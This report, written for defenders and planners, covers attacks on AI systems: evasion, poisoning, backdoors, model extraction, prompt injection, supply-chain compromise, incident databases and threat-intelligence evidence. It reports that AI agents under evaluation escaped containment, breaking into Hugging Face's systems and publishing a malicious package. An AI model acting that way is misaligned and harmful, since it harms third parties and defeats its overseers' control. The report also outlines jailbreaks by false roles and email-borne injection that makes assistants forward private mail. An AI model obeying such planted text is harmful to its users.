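# Anticipating attacks on AI systems from threat intelligence, adversarial research and red-team exercises

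## Attacks on AI systems and the evidence about them

Anticipating attacks on AI systems means working out in advance who is likely to attack, how they will do it, and which defences to fund first. For ordinary corporate networks, security teams answer these questions largely from past breaches, because decades of break-ins have left a detailed record of how intruders get in and what they do next. Organisations have used machine-learning models for years as spam filters, malware detectors and face-recognition gates, and they now deploy language models that read email, search files and operate other software. But few deliberate attacks on AI systems have been documented, and those few involve very different kinds of system.

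Suppose a company gave its staff an AI assistant three weeks ago. The assistant is built on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to write responses to requests. It reads incoming email, searches internal documents and can send messages. The security team can pay for perhaps two new protections this year. It could screen incoming text for planted instructions, restrict what the assistant may send, or vet the software packages and model files the assistant depends on. Three weeks without a breach is weak evidence that the assistant is safe, and most breaches at other firms involved very different systems. The team therefore needs other evidence to decide which protections to buy.

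### Attacks, misuse and accidents

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate act that makes the system misbehave, leak information or stop working, or that steals the system or access to it. This definition excludes crimes that use AI as a tool against a person or an ordinary computer, such as writing phishing emails or faking a voice. It also excludes failures with no attacker. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) mentions a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian and a trading algorithm that set off a "flash crash", both from a public database of AI incidents. These are serious harms, but a defender who counts them as attacks will misjudge what attackers do.

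Jailbreaks, in which a user gets a chatbot to ignore its restrictions, say to help with malware, can be hard to classify as either attacks on AI or attacks that use it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts them as attacks on the model, with "misuse enablement" as the goal. That seems right, since the user has made the system do what its owner forbade. Any later attack with the malware is a separate one, with AI as the tool.

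The NIST taxonomy is narrower than the definition above because it covers only adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of learned models. Vassilev and colleagues leave ordinary cyberattacks on the surrounding platform to older security taxonomies. That boundary is sensible for a research field, but a security team that used it to set a budget would overlook serious threats, since a thief who steals a password and copies the model file does at least as much damage as one who reconstructs the model from its answers to carefully chosen queries. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape when Developing*, a survey from Sandia National Laboratories, go further and argue that ordinary intrusions against the AI part of a system are often more practical than the mathematical attacks.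 Their claim depends heavily on the condition that the attacker already has access to the network.

### The main classes of attack

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks first by what the attacker wants to break: the system's availability, the integrity of its outputs, the privacy of its data and design, or (for models that generate text and images) the limits on its use. One method can serve several of these goals, so sorting attacks by method makes planning easier. Five methods cover most types of attack.

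Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model misjudges it. In a laboratory example, researchers made a vision model misread a road sign by putting black and white stickers on it. Evasion also occurs in real use. Researchers studied a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake login screens that steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector's image classifier had marked as uncertain, they found 100 that attackers had altered to evade it. The attackers had used crude methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images, with no sign of the optimisation methods common in the research literature. MITRE (2023), a US non-profit research organisation, cites losses of over $77 million from an evasion attack on a facial recognition system that a foreign tax authority used.

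In data poisoning, the attacker plants material in the training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. Around 2016, spammers sent millions of emails to try to change what Gmail's spam filter had learned to treat as spam, so that later malicious mail would pass. Vassilev and colleagues name only two other real cases: Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which Twitter users corrupted in under 24 hours, and a malware-classification service that received misleading ransomware samples. All three systems kept learning from whatever the public sent them. A model trained once on a fixed collection can't be poisoned that way, but large language models are exposed in another way because their developers gather text from all over the web. When a published dataset is a list of web addresses, an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and replace their content.

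A more dangerous kind of poisoning plants a backdoor in the model, which then works normally until a trigger appears in its input. Smith and Ingram reproduce an example in which a small yellow square on a stop sign causes the model to classify it as a speed limit sign. Ordinary accuracy tests will not catch this unless the test images happen to include the square.

In model extraction, an attacker steals a model by sending it many queries and using the answers either to work out its internal design or to train an imitation, which the industry calls a distillation attack. NIST classes extraction as a privacy attack because it leaks confidential information about the model. Vassilev and colleagues cite a demonstration by Nicholas Carlini and others, who queried commercial language models and recovered the width of their internal layers and the final matrix that turns the internal state into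 scores for possible next words. Matthew Jagielski and others showed that exact extraction is impossible, and that even a functionally equivalent copy generally takes a prohibitive amount of computation. These results don't rule out an approximate copy that is good enough to sell or to practise other attacks on.

Prompt injection is the class of attack that should worry the company with the email assistant. A language model receives its instructions and its working material as one stream of text, so it can treat text in a document as a command. Databases had a similar flaw decades ago, which attackers exploited by typing commands into web forms. In direct injection, the user types the hostile text. In indirect injection, a third party puts it into a web page, file or message that the model later reads, and the user is usually the victim. Researchers have demonstrated how an attacker could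 use an email to instruct an assistant to forward private messages to the attacker, or to send the same malicious email to everyone in the user's contact list, so that it spreads like a worm.

Finally, an attacker can compromise something the AI system depends on, which is called a supply-chain compromise. In late 2022 someone uploaded a malicious package named "torchtriton" to the main public index of Python software. PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models, had a genuine component with the same name, which its developers kept on their own index. Under a common setting, the installation program preferred the public index, so it downloaded the malicious package, which sent usernames, network addresses and files from the victim's machine to the attacker. Model files can carry malware too. Smith and Ingram report that more than 100 malicious models were discovered in early 2024 on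 Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The files exploited a storage format that lets code run when somebody loads the model, and people were still finding such files a year later.

Under the narrow definition, torchtriton falls outside NIST's taxonomy because nothing in it exploits the statistics of machine learning, even though its victims were people building AI.

### What the attacker knows and can reach

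Researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including the model's architecture and its parameters (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). A black-box attacker sees only the inputs and outputs. A grey-box attacker's knowledge is somewhere in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters.

The difference is easiest to see in evasion. Let $x$ be an image, $y$ its correct label, and $L(x, y)$ the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. A white-box attacker can compute how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel, which is the gradient $\nabla_x L$, and then push every pixel a tiny distance $\epsilon$ in whichever direction makes things worse:

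$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

This is the Fast Gradient Sign Method, which takes a single step. The model can give different answers for $x$ and $x'$, even though they may look identical to a person.

Keeping a model's parameters secret prevents an attacker from computing that gradient directly, but it gives limited protection because other methods exist. One is to query the model repeatedly and use its answers to estimate where its output changes. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Another is to build a substitute model, develop an attack with full knowledge of it, and try the result on the real target. This often works because different models learn similar decision boundaries, and researchers got past the email protection of the security firm Proofpoint in roughly this way. For language models, the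 substitute may be a free download with public parameters, which an attacker can use to develop hostile text to try on a closed model.

White-box results need careful reading because they show that a weakness exists, but not whether anyone outside the laboratory could get into a position to use it. Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers assume full knowledge of a system mainly to test it against the worst case.

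An attacker's access is separate from their knowledge. An attacker may control some of the training data, the model's parameters, its source code, the queries it receives, or the outside material it reads, and each class of attack requires particular kinds of access. Poisoning requires some control over training, which is why Vassilev and colleagues call it difficult to mount in the real world. For indirect prompt injection, an attacker only needs to be able to place text where the model will read it. Anyone who knows an employee's address can do this to the email assistant. A team can therefore make some progress before it has any evidence about attackers, by listing who has which kind of access to its system. If the company never trains a model on its users' messages, those users cannot poison one that way, and the company can spend the money elsewhere, although the supplier who trained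 the underlying model may still have the problem.

### Threat intelligence and its catalogues

Access determines who could attack, and security teams use threat intelligence to find out who does. Krawczyk and colleagues describe threat intelligence as collecting, analysing and sharing information about threats so that organisations can anticipate, detect and respond to attacks. This information covers the attackers, the weaknesses they exploit, their techniques, and indicators of compromise.

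A technique is a way of reaching some goal, while an indicator of compromise is an observable trace of a particular attack, such as a network address or the digital fingerprint of a file. In the torchtriton case, the indicators included the package's name and the malicious program inside it. The technique was to register a trusted component's name in a place where the installer would look first. Searching for the indicators will find machines that this attack hit, but the next attacker will pick another name, so stopping later attacks requires a defence against the technique. Indicators may be even less useful for defending AI systems, because an attacker can reword a planted instruction endlessly and no two versions need match. One of the research questions that Krawczyk and colleagues set themselves is how to measure whether a new file or text resembles a known bad one.

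Intelligence work is a cycle that starts with a question someone needs answered to make a decision. The question should be narrow enough to show analysts what to leave out, so "Is anyone planting instructions in email to hijack assistants like ours?" is much better than "What are the threats to AI?" Analysts then collect relevant reports from security vendors, published case studies, the assistant's own logs and information from peers at other firms. They assess how each source could know what it claims, whether two reports rely on the same original source, and how closely the reported targets resemble their own system. They then give a judgement and state their confidence in it. The team acts on that judgement, and whatever it still doesn't know becomes the next question.

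ATT&CK, a free catalogue of attackers' behaviour that MITRE maintains, is mainly meant to give analysts at different organisations the shared terms they need to pool their findings. It lists tactics, which are an attacker's goals at each stage (such as getting in or stealing credentials), and the techniques for reaching each goal. The part that covers corporate systems has 227 techniques under 15 tactics, and entries on 178 groups of attackers, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). The catalogue lets an analyst label an intruder's behaviour, a tester reproduce it, and an engineer check whether the company's alarms would detect it.

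MITRE modelled ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, on ATT&CK. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) says that MITRE created it because traditional security models do not fully capture the attack paths that AI introduces. The two catalogues look alike but rest on different evidence. MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as grounded in real-world observations. ATLAS draws on real attacks too, but it also includes realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups, presumably because a catalogue of observed attacks alone would have been very short. An entry in ATLAS therefore does not prove that any criminal has used the technique. Since September 2025, each entry has carried a label for the strength of its evidence, and MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines these labels.

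ATLAS is also smaller than ATT&CK, with 66 techniques and 33 case studies in that September release, and it changes more often. MITRE now updates it monthly, while ATT&CK gets two major versions a year. Defenders of an AI system need both, since an intruder may steal a password by conventional means before turning to the model. The two increasingly overlap. ATT&CK text reproduced by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE research centre, already mentions attackers who hide prompt injections in emails as invisible characters, and the October 2026 release of ATT&CK added techniques focused on AI.

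### Four kinds of evidence

Any such catalogue, and any decision about the email assistant, draws on four kinds of evidence. Incident records are accounts of events in which somebody harmed or breached a real system, and defenders use them to learn what happened. Intelligence reports, in which companies and governments describe the attackers they have been watching, are evidence of what attackers are doing. Attack research, in which academics and security specialists devise and publish attacks, establishes what is possible. In a red-team exercise, an organisation authorises people to attack its own system to find out what works against it.

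Threat intelligence, adversarial research and red-team exercises can produce different findings without contradicting one another. Researchers have shown that a planted email can hijack an AI assistant, but a red-team exercise might find that a particular company's assistant ignores every such email the testers write. The company's team would still not know whether anyone outside was attempting the attack.

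## What counts as an incident, and what a short record can show

The company's team could check public incident records to find out whether outsiders are attempting such attacks. Several organisations keep these records, but they define "incident" differently, so the team needs to choose its own definition before counting.

### Incidents, hazards, vulnerabilities and near misses

For a defender's purposes, an incident is an event in which a real system outside a test suffered harm or a breach.

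A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could exploit, whether or not anyone has. In 2025 researchers at Aim Security found one, which they named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a user's email and documents. An email with planted instructions could make Copilot send out company data, even if the recipient never opened the email. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and according to MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) there is no evidence that an attacker ever used it.

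A near miss is an attack that reached a real system but did no harm. In July 2025 somebody inserted malicious code into an extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's AI assistant for programmers. The code was meant to start an AI agent and instruct it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon shipped the code in an official release and took about a week to withdraw it. No customer lost anything, because a syntax error stopped the code from running.

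A hazard is any event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. The security company Trend Micro found more than 8,000 private stores of packaged software that were misconfigured and open to the internet, with over 1,000 AI models inside. Outsiders could change the contents of about 70% of the stores. This exposure is a hazard even if nobody accessed or changed a model.

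The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that sorts events in the news into incidents and hazards. It counts an event as an incident if an AI system led to actual harm, a much broader test than the definition above. *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks*, for example, is an entry about a Google report on criminals who use AI agents. Software labelled it an incident because malicious use of AI had directly caused harm. The OECD warns readers not to report what the monitor displays as its official view. In most of what the entry describes, AI was the attackers' tool rather than their target. The entry also covers attacks around the world in 2025 and 2026, so counting entries doesn't show how many attacks occurred.

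The AI Incident Database, which the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains with public contributions, uses a looser definition than the OECD's. According to Krawczyk and colleagues, it defines an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system. The Amazon Q case would be an incident under this definition but a hazard under the OECD's.

### Hard cases

Whether a breach at an AI company counts as an attack on AI depends on what the thief reaches. A thief who logs in with an employee's stolen password and reaches only the payroll has committed an ordinary breach. If the thief reaches the model files, or can run the model at someone else's expense, it is an attack on an AI system, even if the thief used no technique specific to AI. MITRE applies much the same rule. Its catalogue includes criminals who used stolen cloud credentials to reach hosted language models and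 set up a way to give other criminals access. Sysdig, the security company that discovered them, estimated the worst-case cost to a victim at $46,000 a day for a single model.

SC Media's summary of an incident roundup by the OWASP Generative AI Security Project, which publishes security guidance, includes a case that is harder to classify. In 2026, self-spreading malware in software packages compromised two OpenAI employees' devices, and OpenAI lost a limited amount of credential material. This part looks like an ordinary breach, since the account mentions no access to a model. The same malware also exploited configuration files of AI coding assistants to keep itself running on developers' machines. That part did abuse AI systems, so a careful analyst would record the two separately.

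Attacks by researchers on live products are also hard to classify. In 2020 an outside researcher found that anyone could register an account on the private code repository of Clearview AI, which makes a face-recognition tool for police. The repository contained working credentials and storage keys that opened 70,000 video samples. In January 2026 the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a poisoned add-on for ClawdBot, a personal AI assistant now called OpenClaw, and 16 users ran it within eight hours. The add-on only contacted his server and warned the users. MITRE labels the Clearview case an incident and the ClawdBot case an exercise.

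A principle that produces both labels is hard to find. Each researcher got into systems belonging to people who had not agreed to a test, so both events are incidents by the definition above, but neither is evidence that criminals are active. The problem goes away if the record states separately whether an outsider breached somebody's real system and whether that outsider meant harm. For EchoLeak, the answer to both is "no", as far as anyone knows.

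The breach of the model-sharing site Hugging Face is the hardest to classify. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's production systems without direction from a human attacker. SC Media reports that the agents ran code on 41 of the platform's "dataset workers", which process data, and reached private repositories, credentials and connected infrastructure.

This was an incident at an AI platform. But an attack, as defined earlier, is a deliberate act, and no person chose Hugging Face as a victim. Whether a software agent can act deliberately is debatable, but a defender can set that question aside and ask what the event helps to predict. It is weak evidence of how often criminals or governments attack AI platforms, so it should be left out of that estimate. It belongs in an estimate of how often other people's agents escape containment, which depends on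 how many agents the laboratories run and how well they contain them. Hugging Face needed defences against both human attackers and escaped agents.

SC Media describes a second escape, in which an Anthropic model under evaluation published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The known victims include a security vendor, but nothing in the account suggests that the target was an AI system. The case therefore falls outside this report's subject, although the kind of attacker is the same.

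### What the databases hold

By March 2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,366 incidents, drawn from 5,499 reports. Its records don't reliably show what share of these incidents were deliberate attacks on AI systems. Krawczyk and colleagues explain that the fields for details such as the attacker's intent are optional and that contributors fill them in inconsistently. Many of the incidents are accidents, like the pedestrian's death mentioned earlier, or cases of people misusing AI against others.

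The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is far smaller, with 40 vulnerabilities, all from 2022 and 2023, and 10 reports. AI systems have had weaknesses since then too, but AVID relies on volunteers to submit entries, and Krawczyk and colleagues think it needs more contributions. One of the two reports from 2025 describes a real defect that involved no attacker. A model that judges whether a text is positive or negative gave biased scores to the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" depending on the country.

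ATLAS is the most useful of the three for a defender because it is about attackers. It had 15 case studies in October 2021 (MITRE, 2021), 33 by September 2025, 42 by November 2025 and 68 in the July 2026 release. MITRE labels only 18 of those 68 as incidents. The other 50 are exercises, in which researchers or red teams showed that an attack would work. The proportion of incidents was about the same in November 2025, at 11 of 42.

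Even 18 is too high for the present purpose. Sorting the entries by what MITRE reports about each gives the following.

| What happened | Cases that MITRE labels as incidents | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Someone attacked an AI system or its supply chain, and the attack took effect | Poisoned ransomware samples; face-recognition fraud at a Shanghai tax office; the Tay chatbot; the torchtriton package; identity fraud against ID.me; hijacked Ray clusters; stolen access to cloud models; the fake Postmark connector; mass copying of Claude's abilities; the Storm-2139 group's jailbreaking service | 10 |
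| An attempt, or a tool for sale, with no recorded victim | The Amazon Q extension; malware with instructions aimed at AI analysts; phishing pages with altered logos; the ProKYC deepfake kit; malicious models on Hugging Face | 5 |
| Attackers used AI as a tool against something else | The SesameOp and LAMEHUG malware | 2 |
| Researchers found the weakness | Clearview AI | 1 |

Some of the sorting is debatable. The phishing pages fooled the classifier that looked for copied logos, and they count as a near miss only because other parts of the same detector caught them. ProKYC's makers sell criminals fake identity documents and videos for defeating face checks, and at least one buyer has probably succeeded. But the case describes how a buyer could use the kit and doesn't report an actual fraud.

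That leaves ten attacks in about ten years, and they have little in common. In the ID.me case, a man put on wigs to match forged driving licences, got past an automated identity check and collected at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits. In the Ray case, attackers found computing clusters that their owners had left open to the internet without a login, and used them for at least seven months. The fake Postmark connector was a software package that let AI agents send email through a commercial mail service. Its author published harmless versions until it had more than 1,000 downloads a week, then released one that secretly copied every message to himself. Four of the ten attacks (torchtriton, Ray, the stolen cloud access and Postmark) required no knowledge of machine learning.

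For the company with the email assistant, the most important fact about the list is that none of the ten incidents is an indirect prompt injection against an assistant, the attack it fears most. About twenty of the 50 exercises are attacks of this kind, against products from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and at least five of those begin with an email that the assistant reads. Researchers keep succeeding with the attack, but the catalogue has no confirmed case of a criminal doing so. Either criminals rarely do it or nobody is catching them, and the company can't tell which from the list alone.

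The growth of the catalogue doesn't settle the question either. It took almost four years to grow from 15 case studies to 33, then more than doubled in ten months. Monthly updates may account for some of the speed-up, and MITRE often adds events long after they happened. The altered phishing pages date from December 2022 but were added in September 2025. Storm-2139, a group that sold ways to bypass the safeguards on Microsoft's hosted models, was active by December 2024 but was added in June 2026. Because of such delays, the most recent year will nearly always appear to have had fewer incidents than it did. The July 2026 release includes just one incident dated 2026 and omits the Hugging Face breach.

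### Published totals and breach surveys

Some counts are much larger. Krawczyk and colleagues cite an analysis of 500 adversarial attacks, which a 2025 preprint attributes to a dataset with MITRE ATLAS in its name. The analysis assigns 53.6% of the attacks to weaknesses in models, 35.2% to data and 11.2% to deployment. The 500 items cannot all be attacks that MITRE documented in ATLAS, because ATLAS held far fewer case studies that year. Krawczyk and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, and until someone does, the percentages are not a sound basis for budget decisions.

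*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) covers 93 distinct threats, of which 55 came from research papers, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 26 from ATLAS. So well over half are threats that researchers have demonstrated or proposed. The paper describes the 26 from ATLAS as "real-world incidents", but MITRE had labelled only 11 case studies that way by November 2025. If each threat corresponds to one case study, at least 15 of the 26 were exercises. Dividing the 12 threats from the AI Incident Database by its 1,366 entries would not give the share of entries that were attacks, because Foundjem and colleagues collected distinct threats and did not classify every entry.

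The paper's list of techniques may still be correct, but it is a poor guide to how often each one is used, because the number of papers about an attack depends on what interests researchers.

The annual breach reports from IBM and Verizon, which security teams often quote, offer another source besides the databases, but their figures depend on who contributes to them and how the questions are worded. IBM's study of breach costs covers organisations that have already had a breach. If a tenth of them reported a breach of an AI system, the share among all organisations would be lower by an unknown amount. Verizon pools cases from investigators, police forces, insurers and other contributors, so an attack can appear only if someone has noticed and investigated it. A firm could answer yes to "Did the breach involve AI?" if an attacker hijacked its model, but also if an employee pasted secrets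 into a chatbot or fell for an AI-written phishing email, neither of which is an attack on an AI system.

### From few incidents to low risk

A sceptical finance director might look at ten attacks in ten years and ask why the company should spend anything. The argument is a reasonable one and deserves to be set out properly:

1. The record captures most of the attacks that happen.
2. The coming years will resemble the years in the record.
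3. The record contains few attacks, relative to the number of AI systems in use.
4. So the chance that an attacker will hit any particular system is low.

The third premise is probably true, though nobody can quantify it without knowing how many AI systems there are. The problems with the argument are in the other two premises.

There are several reasons to doubt that the record captures most attacks, the simplest being that victims may not notice them. The Ray attackers were able to operate for seven months partly because the software's makers disputed that the missing login was a flaw, and disputed flaws do not show up in routine scans. A user of the fake Postmark connector would have seen every email arrive normally. Prompt injection may be even harder to notice, because a hijacked assistant forwards a document using its own account and permissions, and the log entry can look exactly like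 one for a document the user asked it to send.

Victims who do notice an attack may keep quiet, since disclosure can lead to lawsuits and embarrassment, and many have no duty to tell the public. The ATLAS file has some indirect evidence of this, because MITRE names who reported 17 of the 18 incidents. The maker or provider of the system reported six of them (Microsoft two, and PyTorch, ID.me, Amazon and Anthropic one each). Security companies and research teams reported nearly all the others. None of the reports came from an ordinary business that had bought an AI assistant and discovered an attack on it, though such businesses must vastly outnumber AI developers. It seems much more likely that they have no habit of reporting attacks and no obvious place to report them than that none of them has ever been attacked.

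A firm that discovers a stolen password will record the theft, but may never note that the password gave access to an AI model. If it doesn't, an investigator who searches the firm's records for "AI" will miss the incident.

These are reasons to think that the record is incomplete, but they don't show how incomplete it is. Krawczyk and colleagues state that many attacks go unreported or come to light only after deployment, but they give no figure. A figure would be hard to get because it would take a second, independent way of finding attacks to see how many the record had missed.

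The finance director could reasonably reply that undetected attacks may be few, and that those that exist may be harmless. Serious harm tends to come to light. ID.me and the California benefits agency did eventually identify the fraud by the man in the wigs, and a wiped disk is hard to overlook. Failed attempts leave less of a trace, and the record already includes several weak ones. For example, the malware that told AI analysts to answer that they had detected no malware failed against every model that Check Point researchers tried. Criminals may also prefer methods they know. Google, which is well placed to notice, reported no direct attacks by state-backed groups on frontier models in 2025.

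This reply is fairly strong for fraud and sabotage, because the victim usually ends up missing something, but weak for copying. A company whose confidential emails somebody has read still has the emails, and it may never connect a lost contract or a later extortion attempt with its assistant. Even the mass copying of Claude through about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries, which Anthropic blamed on three Chinese AI companies, was visible only to the one firm that could see the traffic. A small, careful thief would be much harder to spot. The email assistant mostly exposes the company to copying, so the lack of reported incidents should not reassure the team much.

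The second premise, that the future will resemble the record, fails because the systems keep changing. ATLAS has four exercises against OpenClaw, all dated within ten days in January and February 2026. A team that relied on a record ending in December 2025 would have learned nothing about that assistant, or about the danger of an agent that holds its owner's passwords and runs commands. Even if the rate of attacks per system stays constant, doubling the number of systems doubles the number of attacks. The rate may also rise, because working out how to hijack a new kind of assistant is more worthwhile for an attacker when a million firms use one than when a hundred do.

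An incomplete record of a changing world is compatible with both a high rate of attacks and a very low one, so it does not show that attacks are frequent.

### What an empty record can rule out

A little arithmetic shows how much protection from bad news a clean record gives. Count exposure in system-years, where one system-year is one system running for one year. Suppose successful attacks happen at a steady average rate of $\lambda$ per system-year, independently of one another. Over $n$ system-years one would expect $\lambda n$ attacks, and the probability of getting none at all is $e^{-\lambda n}$. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with an empty record, set that probability to 5% and solve:

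$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the 95% upper bound. At any higher rate, a record this clean would turn up less than one time in twenty.

The company's own record covers one assistant for three weeks, or 3/52 of a system-year, so the bound is 52 successful attacks a year. Three weeks without a successful attack therefore can't rule out an average rate of one a week.

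Pooling experience across firms lowers the bound a lot. If sixty firms have each run a similar assistant for a year without an incident, $n$ is 60 and the bound is 5% a year. That might be low enough to justify spending the money elsewhere, provided the firms would have noticed and reported an attack.

Now suppose that only a fraction $d$ of attacks gets detected and reported. The expected number in the record is then $d\lambda n$ instead of $\lambda n$, and the bound becomes $3/(dn)$. With one attack in five coming to light, the same sixty quiet firms support a bound of only 25% a year. (Strictly, that is 25 attacks per hundred system-years. Since an unlucky system can suffer two, the chance that a given system suffers at least one in a year is about 22%.)

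| Share of attacks that reach the record | Bound after 60 quiet system-years | Bound after 600 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5 per 100 system-years | 0.5 |
| One in five | 25 | 2.5 |
| One in twenty | 100 | 10 |

One in five is only an illustration, and the bound changes in direct proportion to whatever figure replaces it. If a tenth as many attacks are caught, ten times as many quiet firms can give the same bound, but a team that has no idea what $d$ is has no bound. A team can estimate detection for its own system by staging attacks and counting how many its monitoring picks up, but it can't do this for the other 59 firms.

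A bound of 25% is an upper limit on the rate, not an estimate that a quarter of assistants will suffer an attack this year. The true rate could be 1%, or nearly zero, and the record would look the same. The bound applies to next year only if the rate holds steady, which is the finance director's second premise.

The assumption that attacks are independent may cause the largest error. The sixty firms could easily all use the same assistant. A flaw like EchoLeak exists in every customer's copy until the supplier fixes it, so an attacker who found it first could have tried it on all of them in the same week. For that kind of attack, a year of records from sixty firms using one product is much closer to one observation than to sixty, and with $n = 1$ the bound is three a year.

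## What threat-intelligence reports observe

The company can watch only its own assistant, but some organisations, such as Google, can watch attackers across thousands of systems. Google runs a large language model, Gemini, and can examine the requests that hackers send to it. It also owns Mandiant, a firm that businesses call in after a break-in. The Google Threat Intelligence Group combines evidence from Gemini and Mandiant with its own tracking of criminal and state-backed groups. It published findings on AI in February, May, September and November 2026. How much analysts can report depends on what evidence they can access.

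### Where the observations come from

A company that hosts a model keeps records of who uses it and what they ask. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini write out its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. The prompts included an instruction to reason in the user's own language. The questions covered many kinds of tasks, and Google inferred that somebody wanted to copy Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. Probably only the host could have detected the campaign, since any one of the prompts might have come from an ordinary user.

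A company that hosts an AI model can't see requests to a competitor's model, or to one that attackers run themselves. Google suspects a Chinese-linked espionage group, UNC6508, of breaking into cloud accounts to run a freely downloadable model there, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). No model provider could monitor a model run this way. An instruction planted in an email is also hard for the host to detect, because it arrives inside a normal request from a paying customer.

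Incident responders see what happens inside a victim's network. SecurityBrief recounts a case from Google's September edition in which an intruder used an exposed access token to get into a company's cloud account, then switched on its AI services, set up computing capacity and requested a higher GPU quota. Investigators can reconstruct these steps from the victim's records, but only after the victim notices something and calls them in. Theft of AI services, known as LLMjacking, is fairly easy to notice because the victim gets the bill, whereas an attacker who quietly reads a company's mail through its AI assistant runs up no such charges. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) reports that in some of Mandiant's 2026 LLMjacking cases the fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day, and in the worst they reached $1 million before anyone stopped the abuse.

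Analysts sometimes find servers that attackers have left unsecured. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes one that Google found. It had a control panel for managing more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys to AI services. Such servers provide unusually direct evidence, but only about careless attackers.

Criminal markets show what thieves think they can sell. On Russian- and Chinese-language marketplaces, Google found underground shops that send customers' requests through a pool of stolen AI accounts. The shops charge between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure use), according to IT-Administrator's *Google warnt*, a German account of the November edition. But sellers can lie about what they offer. The February edition mentions Xanthorox, a criminal service whose makers claimed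 to have their own model when they were using jailbroken commercial ones. Markets also reveal little about spies, because spies keep what they steal.

Analysts find further evidence in malware repositories such as VirusTotal, where anyone can upload a suspicious file and have many antivirus products scan it. Google used samples from one repository to study HONESTCUE, a program that uses Gemini to write part of its own malicious code. A single account had submitted the samples, each slightly different from the last, and Google concluded that one person or a small group was probably testing whether antivirus products would detect them. Repositories are much less useful for attacks that involve no malicious file, because few people who receive an odd email, for example, would think to upload it to a malware scanner.

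#### Decoys and searches of the web

All these sources depend on an attacker choosing a real victim or using a real service. A defender can instead set up a decoy, often called a honeypot, such as an AI server that is open to the internet but has no genuine users. Nobody has an ordinary reason to connect to it, so every connection is worth examining, although some will come from researchers who scan the whole internet.

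Defenders who run decoys can calculate how often attempts occur because they know how many decoys they ran and for how long. If 20 decoys record 60 attempts to use the model without permission in 30 days, each decoy averages one attempt every ten days. However, this rate applies only to servers that look like the decoys and to attackers who scan for them. The decoys won't record an attacker who picks a particular company and writes to its staff. To measure that threat, the defender would need to invent an employee with a convincing inbox and give criminals a reason to write to it.

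Researchers can measure prompt injection on the public web more directly. They can search a large collection of pages for text addressed to an AI model, especially text hidden from human readers, and calculate the share of pages that contain it. They then have to read a sample by hand, because an article about prompt injection may quote the same words as an attack, and a shop owner who hides "recommend this product" in a page has a different aim from a thief who asks for passwords. The result is the share of pages with hostile instructions, but it doesn't show whether any model has obeyed them. The search also leaves out private email, which is how an attacker would reach the company's assistant.

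### What Google reported in 2026

In February, Google reported that during 2025 its analysts saw no direct attacks on frontier models, the most capable ones, from the state-backed and propaganda groups they track. The finding doesn't cover criminals or state groups that Google doesn't track. Because it is limited to direct attacks, it probably also excludes thieves who get into a customer's account. Private companies and researchers, meanwhile, frequently tried to copy Google's models, and Google (2026) warned in its public summary that other businesses with AI models would probably face the same soon. The email company has no model to copy, so neither finding has much bearing on its decision.

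The May 2026 edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that attackers were targeting the software around models, such as the libraries that connect a program to several models and the files that give an agent new skills. One example was a set of malicious add-ons for the OpenClaw assistant, with hidden code that ran on the owner's machine. Google wrote that frontier models themselves "remain highly resilient to direct compromise".

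That last claim seems to mean only that nobody had broken a model's core protections in some new and general way, because the same edition records that attackers got around models' safeguards by giving the models false roles. One group told Gemini that it was an expert in network security checking a router for flaws. Under the NIST taxonomy, such a jailbreak is an attack on the model, and it evidently worked often enough for Google to list it as a technique in use. Even if the narrower claim is true, it would matter little to an attacker who can steal the keys to the model with a malicious software package.

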